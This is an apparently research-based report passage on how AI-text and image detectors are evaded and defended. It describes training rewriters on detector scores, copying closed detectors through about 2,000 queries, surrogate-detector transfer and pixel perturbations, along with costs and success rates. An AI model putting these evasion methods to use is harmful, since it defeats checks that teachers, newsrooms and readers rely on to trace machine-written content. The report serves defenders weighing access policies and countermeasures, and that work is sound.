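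The study covered five detectors: MAGE, RADAR, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and OpenAI's 2019 classifier. The team trained one rewriter against MAGE and another against RADAR, and reported results for these two pairings at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Treatment of the AI text | Caught by MAGE | Similarity | Caught by RADAR | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – | 36.9% | – |
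| Ordinary paraphrasing, no detector scores | 72.4% | 0.854 | 16.5% | 0.877 |
| Training for evasion with the 0.85 limit | 4.3% | 0.857 | 3.6% | 0.850 |
| Training for evasion alone | 0.5% | 0.798 | 1.4% | 0.775 |

The second row helps separate the effect of access from that of rewording. Paraphrasing without any scores reduced detection by MAGE by about 20 percentage points, and training on its scores reduced it by a further 68. For RADAR the reductions were 20 and 13 points, so most of the drop would have occurred even if nobody could query it. However, the two detectors were tested on different collections of text, and RADAR's detection rate was much lower to begin with. Rewrites optimised against MAGE also evaded the other four detectors more often than the originals did.

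Requiring the rewrites to stay closer to their sources almost stopped the attack. MAGE gave them an average 71 per cent probability of being human when the required similarity was 0.85, but only 2 per cent when it was 0.90. However, ordinary paraphrases of the same texts scored only 0.854 for similarity, so a limit of 0.90 rules out a lot of harmless rewording, and a real attacker has no reason to respect it. An AI judge that compared the rewrites with their sources rated them 4.94 out of 5 for equivalence, against 4.96 for ordinary paraphrases and 4.89 for the output of the rewriter trained only for evasion.

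Still, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a rewrite keeps the facts. Wang, Shen and colleagues took a sentence about a vaccine that works in adults but not in children and swapped the two groups. The false version scored 0.93 on BERTScore, well above the limit. The limit also applied only to the average, so individual rewrites could fall below it. In another variant, which used a fixed balance between evasion and similarity, MAGE rated one rewrite as almost certainly human-written even though it ended with a note describing itself as "the final, accurate, and fully paraphrased" version.

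The loss of meaning looks small enough that a student could repair it by reading the rewritten text once. It would matter more to someone who rewrites thousands of articles without reading them.

### Image detectors

Images are easier to optimise than text because a colour value can move by one step out of 255 without anyone noticing, while a word can only be swapped for another word. An attacker who has the detector's weights can work out the most useful change for every pixel and make all the changes at once.

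In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a classifier that had worked well on images from nearly a dozen generators it had never seen. Its AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.0005 when they could alter each pixel by the smallest possible amount. Changing 1 per cent of the pixels this way made half of the fake images pass as real, and changing 4 per cent did so for about 90 per cent. Calculating the changes took under a tenth of a second per image. Making real images look fake was harder, requiring changes to almost 7 per cent of the pixels for the same success rate.

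Detectors improved over six years but remained vulnerable to attack. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built *RAID*, a benchmark of altered images unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name, and attacked seven detectors with full access to each. On unaltered images, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Under a medium limit on the size of the changes, it fell to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. Random noise of the same size did far less damage. Good results on unaltered images gave no protection, since the two detectors that started at 0.99 both fell to 0.00.

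These figures overstate the everyday threat for two reasons. Eddoubi and colleagues altered both real and fake images to make the detector misclassify them, whereas someone spreading fakes can usually alter only the fakes. They also allowed each colour value to change by up to 6 per cent of its range, and they do not claim that changes of that size are imperceptible. Carlini and Farid's attack had neither problem, but it targeted a much older detector.

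A newer kind of detector needs no training on labelled images. It uses the autoencoder found in many image generators, a component that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder tends to rebuild its own generator's images more accurately than photographs, so the detector treats a close match between an image and its rebuilt version as a sign of AI. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered fake images from three generators so that the autoencoder rebuilt them badly, and left the real photographs unchanged. The AUROC of all three detectors they tested fell substantially as the permitted changes grew, and compressing or blurring the images afterwards did not undo the attack.

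That result matters for release because the attack targets part of the image generator, which anyone who can run an open generator already has. Keeping the detector private would hide only which autoencoders the detector uses.

### Laboratory time and decline in use

"Under a day" is how long one skilled team needed to train one model against a detector that did not change. How soon a university's detector stops being worth running also depends on how many students obtain and use such a model, and on how often the university updates the detector. None of the experiments above followed a detector in use, so they don't measure how quickly detection declines in practice.

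The available field evidence is indirect. The AI text that She found with Pangram in published biomedical papers suggests that public access had not made the detector useless by 2025, but it can't show how many authors evaded it. Nicks and colleagues mention that Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, but they attribute the decision to false positives rather than evasion.

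The table therefore shows how much a capable attacker can reduce detection when the detector stays fixed. Some rows give AUROC and others give true positive rates (TPR) at 1 per cent false positives, so the sizes of the drops are not all comparable.

| Test | Attacker's access | Effort | Accuracy before and after | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicks and colleagues, OpenAI classifier | Unlimited scores | Under a day of fine-tuning | AUROC 0.84 to 0.63, or 0.30 with weaker limits | Perplexity up from 8.7 to 9.0, and further for 0.30 |
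| Nicks and colleagues, Originality on creative writing | Paid queries with scores | Two hours for the first round | TPR 89% to 32%, then 23% after a second round | No separate figure |
| Rivera Soto and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments | Unlimited scores | Fine-tuning on pairs of comments | AUROC 0.65 to 0.35 (StyleDetect 0.97 to 0.96) | No separate figure |
| Rivera Soto and colleagues, imitation of human authors, best detector on one blog post | Scores from a classifier the team built | Just over a day on eight graphics processors | AUROC at up to 1% false positives, 0.91 to 0.59 | Meaning score 0.85, against 0.93 for ordinary paraphrasing |
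| Wang, Shen and colleagues, MAGE | Unlimited scores | Fine-tuning on 1,000 AI texts | TPR 92.2% to 4.3% | BERTScore 0.857, about the same as ordinary paraphrasing |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues, RADAR | Unlimited scores | Similar fine-tuning | TPR 36.9% to 3.6% | BERTScore 0.850, slightly below ordinary paraphrasing |
| Carlini and Farid, image classifier | Weights | Under 0.1 seconds per image | AUROC 0.95 to 0.0005 | Too small to see |
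| Eddoubi and colleagues, seven image detectors | Weights | A short calculation per image | AUROC 0.73–0.99 to 0.00–0.05 | Measurable distortion, possibly visible |

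## Whether keeping a detector closed protects it

The attackers in those laboratory tests had a detector's weights or as many of its scores as they wanted. A detector's owner can refuse to provide either, but "closed" can describe two different arrangements. Pangram, GPTZero and other commercial detectors keep their weights private but answer queries from almost anyone, while a restricted detector answers only approved users.

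Hiding only a detector's weights seems to give little protection, because a few thousand queries can be enough to build a usable copy. Blocking queries as well makes evasion less reliable, but attackers can still practise on other detectors.

### What an owner gains from closure

Hiding the weights stops attackers from calculating how each change to a text affects the detector's score, and refusing their queries stops them from confirming in advance that an altered text will evade detection. The operator knows who its approved users are, so it can trace a strange pattern of queries to an account. If an evasion method spreads, the operator of a hosted detector can replace the detector for every user at once.

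Stray and colleagues list six levels of access, from publishing the code and training data to letting only the developers use the detector. The biggest difference is between software that people run themselves and a hosted service, because only the operator of a service can cut off an attacker.

Aviv Ovadya, one of the four authors, has worked on access to detectors since the "detection dilemma" paper. He and his co-authors ask who gets access, what kind of access they get, and how to choose them. The answers affect one another. For example, an operator could safely admit more newsrooms if most could only forward a suspicious clip to a trained ally, and a journalism organisation could vet the few that run the detector themselves. The authors see choosing users as a governance problem, because whoever does it has power over who can check a video. They were still holding workshops on all three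 questions when they wrote.

Another option is to restrict a detector temporarily. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2020) summarises the Partnership's recommendations. The research papers would be public. Trusted organisations would get the code immediately and everyone else would get it after 6 to 12 months, which would give defenders a head start.

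The value of the head start depends on what changes in the meantime. Pangram needed an update within about two months of GPT-5.4's release, so a text detector released after a year could already be out of date. In that case, neither attackers nor the newsrooms that had waited would gain much from it. But if the owner's current detector still resembles the old one, attackers can use the released code as an excellent surrogate for the current one. Skilled attackers can also use the papers to start building their own copy on the first day.

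### Practising on another detector

Detectors trained on similar texts tend to learn similar signs of AI writing, so a text that fools one may fool another. An attacker can therefore optimise against a surrogate, a detector they do have access to, without ever querying the closed detector. This is called transfer, and its weakness is that the attacker doesn't find out whether the text fooled the closed detector.

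An annual competition called Voight-Kampff tests whether teams can produce AI text that evades detectors they haven't seen. Teams in one research lab, PAN, build the detectors, and teams in a partner lab, ELOQUENT, produce the text (PAN, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, 2026).

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe their entry in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*. They built a surrogate detector by copying the method of a leading detector from the 2025 competition, but with a smaller language model inside it. They then used the surrogate's scores to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After training, 65 of the model's 66 texts (98.5 per cent) passed the surrogate, up from 1 before.

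That figure includes up to ten attempts at each text, with the surrogate used to choose which one to submit. With a single attempt, 59 per cent passed. The texts also shrank from an average of 551 words to 374, and became more repetitive and less varied in vocabulary.

The hidden detectors were harder to fool. The entry came sixth, with a mean score of 0.320 on a scale where lower is better. A second version, which had passed the surrogate 80 per cent of the time, came seventh with 0.338. The winning entry scored 0.144 and the tenth-placed one 0.926.

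This gap is the competition's closest measure of how much secrecy protects a detector, but it is a rough one. The competition score is not the share of texts that escaped detection, so it can't be subtracted from 98.5 per cent. The hidden detectors also differed from the surrogate in design and training data, and some were probably better. Tommasel and Rodriguez would have needed to attack the same detectors with access to them to find out how much secrecy alone had reduced the attack's success.

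Not all the hidden detectors were exceptionally strong. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one that ranked seventh among the detectors. Its AUROC was 0.979 on the 2025 test texts and 0.891 on the 2026 texts, which PAN had warned could include output from new models and unfamiliar methods of disguising AI text.

Secrecy also didn't stop better-prepared attackers. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that their university's entries took the top five places. For the winning entry, they generated many candidate texts and kept those that did best against eight stand-ins, including trained detectors and general-purpose language models used as judges. A text that passes all eight is more likely to pass a ninth detector than a text that exploits the quirks of a single stand-in.

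Their experiments also suggest that hiding a detector's training data helps protect it. One writing style fooled detectors trained only on the 2025 competition data 93 per cent of the time, but never fooled a detector the team had retrained on its own AI texts and some old books. Another style fooled the competition-trained detectors 19 per cent of the time and the retrained detector 85 per cent. An attacker who didn't know which kind of detector was in use could easily choose the wrong style.

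Text in a third style, an experimental form of storytelling, evaded the first group at least 97 per cent of the time and the retrained detector 65 per cent of the time. This style would be unusual for coursework. When the task was to write a music criticism essay, the retrained detector caught all 14 versions.

### Copying a detector through its answers

An attacker who can query the target detector can submit texts, record the verdicts, and train a surrogate to give the same ones, so they don't have to guess which surrogate resembles the target. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *GradEscape*, then trained a small rewriting model against the surrogate, whose weights they had.

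The researchers first attacked three detectors of their own so that they could compare different levels of access to the same target. A model trained to rewrite text to evade detection, using 2,000 queries to the detector, was about 90 per cent as effective as one trained with the detector's weights. In another test, they used no queries and trained a surrogate, a stand-in for the detector, on 12,000 texts from the same source as the detector's training data. The results were close to those with full access. Keeping the weights secret may therefore achieve little if the training data is public or easy to imitate.

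They then attacked two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, and counted a text as detected if it scored above 0.5. For each detector, they chose two kinds of text that it had handled relatively well.

| Detector | Kind of text | AI texts missed before the attack | AI texts missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling | Answers to questions | 0% | 45% |
| Sapling | Encyclopaedia introductions | 3% | 58% |
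| Scribbr | Answers to questions | 2% | 79% |
| Scribbr | Academic writing | 1% | 66% |

The average after the attack was 62 per cent. Each attack used 2,000 queries, which cost about $10 on Sapling and nothing on Scribbr's web page. In the team's laboratory tests, training a rewriter took less than 50 minutes on a powerful machine, and the finished model could rewrite 100 texts in under two minutes.

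The rewrites kept most of the original wording, but their perplexity at least doubled, which suggests less fluent text. The attacker also needs AI texts of the kind they want to disguise, because a rewriter trained entirely on a different kind was much less effective. A student can easily get suitable texts by asking a chatbot for more essays.

The attack would probably have worked even if the detectors had shown only verdicts and not scores, because the team trained its surrogates on verdicts alone. It did use Sapling's scores to work out which language model the detector probably contained. The same method gave no clear answer for Scribbr, so the team guessed, and the attack still worked.

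Query limits help more against attackers who search for a new disguise for each text than against those who build a reusable rewriter. Meng and colleagues found that an older attack of the first kind needed 500 to 700 queries per text, so with a limit of 100 a day, a student would need five to seven days per essay. At the same limit, collecting 2,000 verdicts for the rewriter from one account would take 20 days, but it could then disguise any number of essays without further queries, and its maker could share it. Lowd and Meek's spammers needed far more queries, but they were looking for a nearly optimal disguise.

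Fees are not a great obstacle either. According to Jabarian and Imas, the commercial detector Pangram charged about one cent in 2025 to check a 200-word blog post, so 2,000 queries of that length would have cost about $20.

The owner of a closed detector can still change it after an attack. Scribbr moved to stronger detectors after the experiments, according to Meng and colleagues, and users didn't have to install anything. The old surrogate might then predict the new detector's output poorly, and the attacker would have to run another round of queries.

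Meng and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't rely on secrecy, in which a language model rewrites every text before it reaches the detector. The rewriting removes many of the small changes an evader has made. It cut evasion to below 20 per cent on news and below 10 per cent in most of the other tests. But it raised the false positive rate from 0.6 to 10 per cent on answers to questions and from 15 to 64 per cent on news, so a school could hardly use such a detector against individual students.

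### Leaks and resale

Restricting queries to approved users blocks the method that Meng and colleagues used, as long as no attacker gains access through one of those users. An approved user might sell access, check texts for a friend, or lose a password. Stray and colleagues warn that people can copy software and hack accounts even when only trusted organisations have a detector.

The risk of a breach grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. With 10 organisations, the yearly chance of at least one breach is about 10 per cent. With 100, it is 63 per cent. The true chance is unknown, but an operator who wants to serve hundreds of newsrooms should probably plan for a breach.

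If the weights haven't leaked, an operator can block a stolen account after a sudden burst of queries. A patient attacker is harder to notice, because 2,000 queries spread over 20 stolen accounts come to only 100 each, about what a busy fact-checker might submit in a month.

A reseller can also hide the attacker's identity. If a member of staff checks essays for a fee, the operator sees that person's queries but not who paid for them. Giving each user a separate account and logging every query would help a later investigation, but the logs would also show which confidential documents a newsroom had checked.

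### Whether closed products do better

The best-known independent comparison of commercial detectors seems to favour closed products. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested Pangram, Originality and GPTZero against OpenAI's old open classifier for GPT-2 text, built on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 extracts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set.

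They also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, on its default setting. The ranges below cover the four AI models, and those in the last column also cover the six kinds of text.

| Detector | Human text flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | AI text missed at about 1% false positives | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–5% |
| Originality | 0.1% | 0.4–14% | 2–21% |
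| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.2–3% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa (open) | 95% | Over 99% | 15–95% |

The paper gives no false positive rates alongside the StealthGPT results, so RoBERTa's figures in the last column are little evidence of how well it distinguishes AI text from human text. It can catch a lot of AI text by flagging nearly everything.

Pangram also did best under a stricter limit of 0.5 per cent false positives, missing at most 0.4 per cent of the AI text. Originality missed between 1 and 23 per cent, depending on the model. GPTZero could not meet the limit without classing every AI text as human, because it gave about 0.7 per cent of the human passages very high scores. Pangram was less reliable on passages under 50 words, where it flagged up to 2.5 per cent of human text. It also missed 22 per cent of very short news passages from Claude Opus 4, in a tiny sample.

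These results don't establish that secrecy helped. The open detector learned to recognise text from a 2019 model, and the economists tested it on text from 2025 models. It failed on AI text that nobody had tried to disguise, and secrecy can't prevent that kind of failure. Newer open detectors, such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, have done far better on undisguised text.

Secrecy also doesn't easily explain the differences among the closed products. GPTZero and Pangram both keep their weights private, but GPTZero missed at least a quarter of the rewritten text in every category, while Pangram missed at most a twentieth. Better training is a more likely explanation. The company's own *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) openly discusses its training method and compares it to curriculum learning, in which the mix of examples changes during training. It also reports higher accuracy for Pangram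 than for GPTZero and Originality on 1,976 documents. A competitor could train a detector with good data and a similar method, then publish the weights.

Pangram's resistance to StealthGPT didn't extend to another humanizer, Undetectable AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, from August 2026, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. The researchers then put the texts through Undetectable AI.

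At a threshold of 0.5, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 older originals. Pangram missed 3 per cent of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article, and GPTZero missed about 15 per cent. Across all three AI versions, Pangram missed 14 to 19 per cent before humanizing and 97 to 98 per cent afterwards. GPTZero missed 38 to 44 per cent before and 96 per cent afterwards.

Pangram caught at least 95 per cent of humanized text in one study and under 4 per cent in the other. The studies used different humanizers, kinds of text and versions of Pangram, any of which could explain some of the difference. The makers of Undetectable AI may also have tuned it against Pangram, which anyone can query, but neither study investigated this. The August study didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless to a real author.

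Closed detectors can also fail against people who never query them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three commercial products on text from models asked to imitate a particular author. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the detectors missed at most 0.7 per cent of AI text from simple prompts, but did worse when the models received samples of an author's writing to copy.

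### What closure costs other people

People outside the company that makes a detector need some way to check its error rates, because these vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022. Some wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, and others flagged nearly all of them. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that detection websites claim 99 per cent success, but that "you have no way to know" without running a benchmark.

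Outsiders can run part of such a benchmark if they can submit texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only verdicts of "AI". For GPTZero, including "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. The researchers couldn't estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which recent applicants had used AI. If the detectors had been open only to approved users, the researchers would have needed the companies' permission even to measure false positives.

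An independent auditor with restricted access to the detector could solve part of the problem. Jabarian and Imas propose routine audits with published results, similar to stress tests for banks. The auditor would have to choose the test texts and publish bad results as well as good ones. A company could discourage this if it decided who got access next time.

An audit of average error rates wouldn't be enough for someone contesting a particular verdict. In the August study, Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 64 per cent of the versions that Gemini had rewritten to improve the prose. Suppose a student is accused after using a chatbot only to polish her essay, and the rules allow this. She could support her account by running both the draft and the polished version through the detector. If access to the detector were restricted, she would need the university's help,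 and if the company had updated it since, the result might not apply to the earlier version that flagged her essay.

Restriction also leaves out newsrooms without the right contacts, the fairness problem that supporters of public release emphasise.

### Separating secrecy from quality

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of access to a detector. An experiment could do so by keeping one detector unchanged and randomly assigning teams of attackers to five levels of access. The first group would know only that the detector exists. The second would get a paper describing its design, the third would get a limited number of verdicts, the fourth would get unlimited scores, and the fifth would get the weights. Every team would have the same time, money and texts to disguise, and independent readers would reject rewrites that had lost the original meaning.

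The organisers would measure the true positive rate at 1 per cent false positives for each group and for a set of undisguised texts. Differences between the groups would measure how much secrecy helps. Repeating the experiment with a second detector, trained on better data, would measure how much detector quality helps. If the better detector with public weights performed as well as the weaker one kept secret, an owner would do better to spend money on training data than on guarding access.

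Meng and colleagues came closest to testing this. They attacked the same detectors with access to the weights and with only 2,000 queries, and found a small difference, but they used one method of attack on fairly small detectors. Giving attackers no feedback at all may protect a detector much more than withholding only its weights. In Wang, Shen and colleagues' test, MAGE caught far more AI text when attackers used ordinary paraphrasing than when they trained a model on MAGE's scores. That comparison doesn't include the attacker a restricted detector is most likely to face, who has no access to it but can practise on several good surrogate detectors.

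The Voight-Kampff competition could fill the gap. PAN already requires detectors to run in isolation on its platform, so the organisers could let a random half of the evading teams query the detectors and compare their results with the other half's.

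## Whether several detectors or frequent retraining hold up better

If attackers can't be kept away from a detector, its owner can still run several detectors together or keep retraining one on the latest evasions. Several detectors usually catch more AI text than one when nobody is optimising against them, but a single attack can defeat them all. Retraining works well against evasions the developer has already seen, so it helps most when the developer is faster than the evaders or when someone can recheck a text long after publication.

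### What combining detectors can do

Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz (2020), in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, recommend combining detectors because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Their example is Assembler, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that pools several detectors of manipulated media.

An ensemble helps only if its detectors make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 20 per cent of AI texts. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same text only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. If they all miss the same texts, the ensemble still misses 20 per cent. Even a partial overlap can remove most of the benefit. If 15 per cent of AI texts fool all three detectors and the remaining misses are independent, the ensemble misses just over 15 per cent.

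The operator also has to decide how many detectors must agree before a text counts as flagged. The table assumes that each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | AI texts missed | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

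With 1,000 AI texts among 10,000, the "any" rule catches 992 of them instead of 800, but it also flags 267 human texts instead of 90. Requiring two flags does much better if false positives are also independent, catching 896 AI texts and wrongly flagging about three human ones. But a student's formal style that misleads one detector may well mislead a second.

Detectors built on different principles make different mistakes when nobody optimises against them. Shill and Nandi tested eleven fixed edits, and no single edit harmed all nine detectors. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 74 to 30 per cent, because it relies on how predictable the words are. The rate for RADAR, a trained classifier, fell less, from 24 to 16 per cent, although it caught little to begin with.

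The "any" rule also produces at least as many false positives as the worst detector in the group. Shill and Nandi added invisible characters to human texts, a change that can also happen by accident. The simplest detector in their test then flagged 98 per cent of these texts, at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent, so an ensemble that included it would flag at least 98 per cent. Removing the characters first brought the rate back to 1 per cent. Cleaning the text would therefore help more here than adding another detector.

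*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) tested an ensemble against a commercial humanizer. The ensemble combined a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, Binoculars, and five simple measurements, such as how much sentence length varies. The table gives F1, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed AI texts and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

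| Method | Ordinary text | After the humanizer |
|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Binoculars | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Five measurements | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The combination did best on ordinary text, but on humanized text it did no better than the five measurements alone. The size of the drop is uncertain because the humanized sample contained only 201 AI texts, while the scores for ordinary text come from a much larger sample.

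### One attack against several detectors

Optimisation can undo the benefit of combining detectors that make independent errors, because an attacker can keep the rare texts that all of them miss. If three detectors each miss 20 per cent of AI texts independently, about one draft in five passes a single detector and one in 125 passes all three. Getting past all three is therefore 25 times as much work for a student pasting drafts into a web page, but a program that can run the detectors privately can easily test 125 drafts.

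*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained one rewriting model against two detectors at once, OpenAI's 2019 classifier and Fast-DetectGPT. The model was fairly small, at 4 billion parameters, and was trained on 10,000 AI texts. It was rewarded mainly for lowering a weighted average of the two detectors' scores, with a small bonus for keeping the meaning. The attack did not use the detectors' weights, but the training settings imply that each detector scored about 240,000 rewrites. At one cent a query, that would cost about $2,400 per detector.

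Ranganath and Ramesh then ran 14,656 new AI texts through the model, once each and without consulting any detector. They tested the outputs with the two detectors used in training and two that were not, Binoculars and MAGE. Each detector's threshold flagged 1 per cent of 15,310 human texts.

| Detector | Used in training? | Original AI text caught | After ordinary paraphrasing | After StealthRL |
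|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI classifier | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Mean of the four | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The mean true positive rate fell to 0.024, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. This is the average of four detectors working separately, not the share an ensemble would catch, but the separate rates limit that share. Under the "any" rule, the four together would catch at least the 8.9 per cent that MAGE catches alone and at most 9.5 per cent, the sum of all four rates. Adding the other three detectors to MAGE would therefore gain almost nothing, and the combined false positive rate would be between 1 and 4 per cent.

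Leaving Binoculars out of the training did not protect it, probably because it relies on word predictability, as Fast-DetectGPT does. MAGE is a harder test of transfer because it is a classifier fitted to labelled examples, and it had the advantage of being tested on texts from the benchmark its developers built it for. MAGE still caught 65 per cent of the texts from an earlier attack model trained against a single detector. Training against two detectors may explain why StealthRL transferred better, but StealthRL also changed the meaning of the texts more.

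Other attacks also work on detectors they weren't optimised against. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that paraphrasing guided by a detector reduced detection rates for all eight detectors it tested, and did so more than ordinary paraphrasing. For images, Eddoubi and colleagues found that changes optimised against several detectors at once worked much better on detectors not used in the optimisation than changes optimised against one.

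StealthRL's rewrites were poor, scoring 2.5 out of 5 for writing quality and 2.6 for preserving meaning from an AI judge, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 for ordinary paraphrases. A student would have to repair many of them by hand. However, rewrites may not have to be this poor to evade detection. In a preliminary test on 1,000 AI texts, a model trained with the same reward scored 4.1 for writing quality, and three of the detectors caught an average of 5 per cent of its output. The paper does not explain why quality was so much lower in the main test. Ranganath and Ramesh did not test commercial detectors, which might have done better.

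Researchers had found a similar weakness in ensembles nine years earlier. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three programs for spotting images altered to fool an image classifier. The system raised an alarm if any of the three did. An attacker who knows all three programs can evade them together by lowering the highest of their scores. This took about 60 per cent more distortion than fooling the unprotected classifier (0.18 instead of 0.11 on their scale), but the changes were still invisible. The three programs also shared many errors. Images optimised against one of them fooled another 96 per cent of the time, though only 21 per cent in the opposite direction. He and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system, whereas StealthRL needed only the scores from two of the four detectors it beat.

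### Training on evasive text

A detector trained on examples of StealthRL's rewrites might have caught them easily. Binoculars' AUROC on them was 0.055, meaning it rated a rewrite as more human than a human text about 95 per cent of the time. An operator with some samples of the rewrites could have learned to treat extremely human-like scores as suspicious.

*RADAR* (2023) was an early attempt to build this kind of training into a detector. It trained the detector alongside a paraphraser that was learning to evade it, which kept adding new rewrites to the training data. The paper's acknowledgements credit two people with examples that weaken the detector. Masrour and colleagues tested RADAR on student essays and found that its default threshold flagged 52 per cent of the human-written ones. When they raised the threshold to flag only 5 per cent of those, RADAR caught 3 per cent of the AI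 essays. Training against one paraphraser had not made it reliable on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, took a simpler approach. They trained two versions of a detector, adding a small amount of text from the better humanizers to the training data for one of them. They put both human and AI documents through the humanizers and kept the original labels, because the detector might otherwise have learned to treat any sign of a humanizer as proof of AI. They then tested both versions on student essays.

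| Measure | Without humanized training text | With humanized training text |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized AI text caught, default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human text flagged, default threshold | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Humanized AI text caught at 5% false positives | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Retraining improved detection by less than three percentage points when both versions were compared at the same false positive rate. The improvement looks larger at the default threshold, but there the retrained version also flagged about twelve times as many human essays. Lowering the first version's threshold would therefore have achieved most of the apparent improvement without retraining. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays were AI-made and humanized, the first version would wrongly flag about 24 of the 9,000 human essays at its default threshold, and the retrained version about 306.

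*MASH* (2026), a study of an attack that rewrites AI text in a more human style, reports a similar trade-off. Retraining a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 of the attack's rewrites cut the attack's success to almost zero on most kinds of text, but the retrained detector was less accurate on undisguised AI text.

Retraining is harder when an evasion is new and the developer has few examples of it. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) tested detectors trained on small samples. With a few dozen examples, RADAR and another detector trained on evasions performed close to chance against a strong humanizing attack. Their own method updates an attacker and a detector in turn, with the attacker learning only from the detector's verdicts. It reduced the average success rate of four attacks to 10 per cent, 3.7 percentage points lower than with earlier detectors.

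### When the attacker adapts again

A retrained detector's success against past evasions is weak evidence that it will catch future ones, because evaders can test against the new version too. Masrour and colleagues tried only one further round. They collected the humanized texts that had fooled their detector and trained GPT-4o to rewrite in the same way. The detector still caught 93 per cent of the new rewrites at its default threshold. But this attacker only imitated past successes and did not use the detector's scores to search for new ones.

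Ren and colleagues ran three rounds with a more persistent attacker, an AI coding agent that wrote instructions for rewriting scientific abstracts. The agent tried each set of instructions on 15 abstracts, studied which ones passed, and revised the instructions. After each round, the researchers retrained their detector on all the evasions so far. In the third round, the retrained detector caught 49 per cent of the newly optimised text. Judging from the paper's accuracy figures, the detector also flagged about 11 per cent of human text. These rates are for single sentences, so whole documents might be easier to classify.

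Evasion became harder. The agent needed 10 candidates to beat Pangram in the first round, then 15 and 35 to beat the researchers' own detectors. Still, testing 35 candidates on 15 abstracts each takes only 525 checks.

The same study tested a detector that adapts to the texts it is checking, without anyone labelling them. It trains on a set of known human texts and a batch of new submissions, looking for a rule that accepts as human all the known human texts and as few of the submissions as possible. Suppose a quarter of the submissions are human. A rule that accepts all human writing must accept at least that quarter, and any other submissions it accepts are AI text. The rule that accepts the fewest submissions is therefore the correct one, provided that human and AI text are separable and the human submissions resemble the known human texts.

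In the third round, this detector caught 99 per cent of AI sentences and flagged about 10 per cent of human ones. It has an advantage over ordinary retraining because it makes its final adjustment after the evaders submit their texts. Many evaders also use the same few tools, so their texts resemble one another and stand out as a group even when each looks human by itself.

The test conditions favoured the method. The batch contained the same kind of evasion that the detector had to catch. AI had written three-quarters of the batch's sentences, although Ren and colleagues found that much smaller amounts of AI text were enough. All the human abstracts dated from 2020, so the detector was never tested on human writing in a newer style, which it might have mistaken for AI. A teacher with one essay has no batch, and the first people to use a new evasion would probably escape detection. Ren and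 colleagues also warn that attackers could submit misleading texts to corrupt the detector, as spammers did with email filters.

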